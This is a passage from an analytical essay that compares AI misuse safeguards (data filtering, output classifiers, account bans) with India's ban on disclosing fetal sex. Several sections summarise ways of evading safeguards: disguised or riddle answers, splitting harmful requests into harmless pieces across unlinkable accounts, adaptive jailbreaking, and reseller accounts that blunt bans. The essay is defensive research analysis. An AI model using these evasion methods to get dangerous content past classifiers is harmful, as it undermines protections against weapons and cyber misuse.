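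No developer is known to sell a model built with removable modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM on models larger than 5 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

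### Who filters, and what science loses

Rathi and Radford name OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that filter training data for safety, and Shilov and colleagues add Anthropic. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such announcements in 2025 and found that no company had explained precisely what it removed or how well its filter worked. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep these details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

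"Filtering" can also mean something much narrower. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns that it is costly, makes errors and can reduce data quality.

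Developers of specialised biological models have gone further. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe filtering training data as the protection these developers rely on. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins, so it predicts the effects of mutations in such proteins much less well. Researchers who design vaccines or study how viruses evolve lose a useful tool. They can retrain the model on the missing data, as an attacker could, but only if they have the technical skill.

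In general language models, the collateral loss is mainly in neighbouring sciences. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mostly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, measures targeting medicine reduced performance on biology questions about a seventh as much as on medical ones. A developer who wanted more certainty would have to remove more of the neighbouring subject, and much of the harm would fall on students and small laboratories without vetted access.

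A model may also fail to detect gaps in its knowledge. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Fable tells users when it hands over a biology question, but a filtered model may give a wrong answer instead. Further training can reduce this problem. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the model trained with placeholders declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

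## How far the ultrasound evidence applies to AI

Developers cannot yet remove a model's hacking skill without making it worse at programming, so they will keep relying on output safeguards for at least some dangerous abilities. India's ban on disclosing fetal sex is the best-measured output restriction. By a rough estimate, it prevented one in four sex-selective abortions, mostly in poorer families. An AI safeguard could do better or worse, because its task differs from a sonographer's in several ways.

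### One bit against a long answer

The sex of a fetus is one bit of information, so a doctor can convey it with a nod or the colour of a pen, and no inspector could recognise every such code. Instructions for making a weapon may run to many pages of materials, quantities and steps, so a classifier has much more to recognise, and a user who wants to disguise them has much more to encode.

Disguising a long answer also tends to make it less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who got models to call chemicals "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles. To measure the loss of accuracy, they put difficult science questions to Claude Opus 4 using two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A sonographer's code avoids this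 loss, because a blue pen can convey the sex as accurately as the word "boy". The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

Anthropic has made disguises harder to use by having one classifier read each question and answer together. Attackers found 2 serious bypasses of this classifier in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for an older system that judged questions and answers separately (13 in 695,000). Similarly, an inspector who had heard the doctor in Uttar Pradesh talk about red and blue ink before the scan would have understood what the pen meant afterwards.

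Some dangerous answers are short, however. A hacker who already has a program of a million lines may need only the six-digit number of the faulty line. The classifier then has to rely almost entirely on the request. The amount of information to be withheld therefore makes AI safeguards for biology look stronger than fetal-sex disclosure bans, but this advantage is much smaller for cybersecurity safeguards.

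### A long answer in harmless pieces

A user can also ask for a long answer in parts that each look harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who does this an inferential adversary. A jailbreaker tries to make the model say something forbidden, whereas an inferential adversary works out the forbidden answer from permitted ones. Their central measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly the attacker believes the correct answer before and after questioning the model. Measured in bits, it is

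leakage = *b* × log₂(*b* / *a*)

where *a* is the probability the attacker gives the correct answer beforehand and *b* the probability afterwards. Multiplying by *b* makes a leak count for little if the attacker still doubts the correct answer. Someone who goes from 10% to 90% gains 2.9 bits. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only 0.03, although both probabilities rose ninefold. A nod from a sonographer takes a parent from about 50% to certainty, which is 1 bit, and nothing remains to leak.

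Glukhov and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small model split each question into parts, asked a larger model the parts and combined the answers. This drew out more information than a standard jailbreaking method in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A typical attack took six exchanges, and the filter flagged fewer than one in ten of them. But picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure.

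If a filter lets each answer leak at most ε bits, and the answers do not build on one another, *k* answers can leak up to *k*ε bits. Limiting the total leak from 100 answers to 0.1 bits therefore requires a limit of 0.001 bits per answer. Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter could guarantee such a limit by withholding answers at random. If an unfiltered answer might leak a whole bit, the filter would have to withhold 999 answers in 1,000, and honest users asking about the same subject would get almost no answers. Commercial filters block far less than this and offer no such guarantee.

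A company can sometimes detect a harmful task split into pieces by looking at a user's requests together. *Magnet* (2026) points out that many safety mechanisms reset with each session, while users keep the information they have gathered. Even if a filter stores every request, it still needs a way to link those that belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker who uses accounts the company cannot connect, and who can retry after a block, will eventually defeat any filter that rarely blocks innocent users. Better identity checks may therefore do more against this kind of attack than a better classifier. India's Form F already ties every ultrasound scan to a named patient, but linking a patient's scans does little to prevent sex disclosure because a family needs only one scan to learn the sex.

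Splitting up a weapons project also requires some idea of its parts. This requirement protects against novices for now, though another AI model can increasingly draw up the plan. Splitting the project reduces the advantage that AI safeguards gain from having a large secret to protect, but does not eliminate it.

### Thousands of doctors and one filter

India's ban depends on the staff of roughly 60,000 registered facilities to comply. If only 1% of facilities disclosed fetal sex for money, that would still be 600, and a middleman needs to know only one. Users can't bribe a classifier or build a relationship with it, which is the clearest advantage of AI safeguards over disclosure bans. They could still bribe a person, such as an employee of an organisation with access to Mythos.

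A single filter also fails in the same way everywhere it is used. A corrupt doctor serves only the families who find him, whereas a jailbreak that works for one user of Fable may work for all of them until Anthropic fixes it. Adding a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that read the text with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. Scores from two text classifiers were more alike than scores from a probe and a text classifier, and combining the probe with a text classifier let the fewest attacks through. The probe takes almost no extra computation because it uses activity the model has already produced. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the combined system flagged only 0.05% of requests.

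A developer can also fix a filter for every user at once, whereas an Indian court that convicts a doctor stops only that doctor. Anthropic had a classifier against the Amazon technique ready 18 days after the June order. But a filter's mistakes also affect every user, and this classifier interfered with ordinary debugging.

Whether a repair comes in time depends on how long the harmful project takes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because an amateur needs a long time to build a weapon, so a developer who responded within a month would be fast enough. The paper leaves as an open problem threats that unfold within days, as many cyberattacks do.

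The advantages of central control apply only within one company's models. An attacker can compare several companies' models, or wait some months for an open-weight model to catch up, and use whichever has the weakest safeguards. In this respect the AI market resembles India's ultrasound clinics, although it has far fewer suppliers.

### Many small harms and one catastrophe

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates yearly risk by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that an attack gets through every stage, and the harm of a successful attack. Sex selection fits this calculation well because each abortion is a separate harm. If families make *n* attempts to learn the sex of a fetus and a share *p* succeed, the damage is proportional to *np*. Halving *p* halves the damage, so India's ban could be worth having even though most illegal tests went ahead.

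With a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, the first success may cause most of the damage. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* for *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. The table compares both kinds of harm at the same leakage rates over 1,000 attempts.

| Leakage rate per attempt | Expected number of small harms | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
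|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attempts to misuse a system, and the leakage rate is the share that succeed. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.5% would prevent about five small harms if each success did a small harm, but if a single success could cause a catastrophe, one would remain almost certain. Cutting the rate from 0.01% to 0.005% would roughly halve both the expected number of small harms and the chance of a catastrophe. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the developer would need a leakage rate of about 1 in 100,000. A safeguard that, like the Indian ban, stopped one attempt in four would give almost no protection against catastrophe, since even ten attempts would almost certainly produce a success.

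But this treats a leaked answer as a completed attack. A person with instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and the chances of completing each stage multiply. Suppose ten people seek the instructions, and each person who gets them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the remaining stages. Without a safeguard, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. A safeguard that stops a quarter of those people lowers the chance by about a quarter, to 0.75%, so a safeguard can reduce the risk even if most people get past it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that multiplying the chances understates the danger when attackers have several ways to complete a stage. AI may also help with the later stages.

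The possibility of catastrophe therefore makes AI safeguards look weaker than disclosure bans mainly when many people could act on a leaked answer. Much of the misuse that developers report is fraud and ordinary break-ins, where each case causes separate harm. A safeguard that stops a quarter of these attempts prevents roughly a quarter of the harm, as with sex selection, provided the blocked users do not get the answer elsewhere.

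### Repeated attempts and account bans

The formula assumes independent attempts, but an attacker who publishes a working jailbreak gives everyone else a much better chance. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, an automated attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for one that learned from which requests the filter allowed and blocked.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose 10% of first attempts succeed across a set of harmful requests. If every request has the same 10% chance, ten attempts at each will obtain answers to about 65% of them. If half the requests have a 20% chance and the other half never succeed, ten attempts will obtain only about 45%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Success on each prompt followed the formula,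 but the average for most models rose more slowly because a few prompts were extremely hard. Using an average leakage rate in the formula therefore overstates how many different answers a persistent attacker will get. It can also understate the danger from someone who would accept any of several answers and can try the easiest one first.

The best published estimate of *p* comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the group's final system and found one serious bypass, meaning one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If attempts were independent, another 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of finding a second, but one success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Experts outside the testing programme had also found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, using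 automated tools and considerable effort.

Estimates of *p* also depend on what testers count as success. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model the same unchanged requests many times. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when another model judged the answers.

Account bans reduce *n*, the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker has 100 hours, and each attempt takes five minutes and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Without bans, he can make 1,200 attempts and has a 70% chance of at least one success. If the company bans him after every ten attempts and a new account takes five hours to obtain, he can make about 170 attempts and his chance falls to 16%. If a new account takes only five minutes, he can make about 1,090 attempts and his chance is 66%. The effect of bans therefore depends on the checks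 on new accounts, and resellers with thousands of accounts can make bans almost irrelevant.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately from other safeguards. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty. India has no comparable way to limit attempts, because a family that one doctor refuses can ask another.

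### Who wants the answer

Millions of Indian families have wanted a son, and many saw nothing wrong in paying for a test, but few people want to build a biological weapon. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out the argument that the people who know how to make one and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the second group the knowledge of the first. An AI safeguard has to keep these two small groups apart, whereas families who want sons and people who can read a scan live all over India. Weak demand makes AI safeguards look stronger, because fewer people try to get around them and sellers can earn little from helping. This applies less to cybercrime, which pays well enough to support a trade in stolen access.

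But a small group of attackers is also harder to pick out among hundreds of millions of honest users, and some of its members are very determined. Clymer and colleagues model determination as the time an attacker is willing to spend, much as a family's determination shows in the price it will pay. If a project takes 60 days with an unrestricted model and evading the safeguards adds another 40, the safeguards stop people who would give up between day 60 and day 100, but not someone willing to spend a year. India's ban likewise had its clearest effect on poorer families. The AI counterpart of a rich family is a state or a well-funded criminal group.

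South Korea's sex ratio returned to normal when few parents still insisted on a son. We cannot expect criminals to lose interest in money, but defence can make the withheld information useless to them. A hacker gains nothing from learning about a flaw that every company has repaired. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, an output safeguard makes evasion harder, while defence lowers either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does.

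The AI abilities that safeguards restrict can also strengthen defence. Anderljung and Hazell note that AI can find flaws for defenders to repair, and that language models can screen out fraudulent messages written by other language models. They suggest that a defender could eventually become invulnerable if flawless code is possible. Ultrasound has no similar protective effect, since telling parents the sex of a fetus does not weaken their wish for a son. An AI filter that blocks defenders along with attackers may therefore prolong the danger it guards against, which is a good argument for programmes that give vetted defenders fuller access.

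Defence also has to work quickly. Son preference in South Korea took about two decades to fade, and the ban stayed in force throughout. An AI safeguard may be effective for only months before open-weight models catch up. That can be long enough to patch widely used software, but probably not to prepare hospitals and vaccine factories for a new disease. Attackers can also move on to targets that nobody has fixed, whereas a couple who no longer mind having a daughter no longer need the test.

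### Counting births and counting misuse

Sex-selective abortions show up in birth statistics even if officials never hear of the tests, because the natural ratio of boys to girls is known. AI misuse has no such baseline, and most of it stays hidden. This makes AI safeguards harder to judge without making them weaker.

Lists of known incidents are a poor substitute. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts mostly reflect who publishes, and that companies seldom report controls that worked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines harms, thwarted attempts and lawsuits in one index and acknowledges that the result is very noisy. Counting thwarted attempts this way can make a company seem to be getting more dangerous when it catches more misusers.

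*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to turn incident counts into rates, as epidemiologists do. It uses a public database that held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It corrects for late reports and bursts of media attention, then divides by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for autonomous cars. For misuse of hosted models, the natural measure would be the number of requests, which companies would have to disclose. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that people working in government would welcome even a lower bound on the number of incidents.

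In cybersecurity, a better outcome measure may be possible. Researchers could take the flaws that attackers exploit each month and test which AI models can find them. If Fable's safeguards work, attacks on flaws that only the strongest models can find should stay rare until an open-weight model catches up, even if attacks on easier flaws increase. A general rise in hacking would affect both groups, so comparing them would help separate the safeguards' effect from that rise. Rastogi and Sharma used the same logic when they compared Indian families with a firstborn girl and those with a firstborn boy. The measure would be imperfect because skilled humans also find difficult flaws and many victims keep attacks secret. But it would cover every supplier, unlike a company's own record of blocked requests. Broad coverage matters because, during China's campaign, the sex ratio improved among the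 monitored second births but worsened among first births.

Waiting to see whether a biological catastrophe happens would be an unacceptable way to judge safeguards, and it would also reveal very little. Ten years without an attack would still be statistically compatible with an average of one every three or four years. Researchers have to measure earlier steps, such as suspicious orders that DNA and chemical suppliers refuse, or the hours that skilled testers need to get past a safeguard. Testing safeguards is much easier for AI than for ultrasound. A laboratory can send a model 100,000 forbidden requests, while an Indian official testing a clinic needs a pregnant woman willing to act as a decoy.
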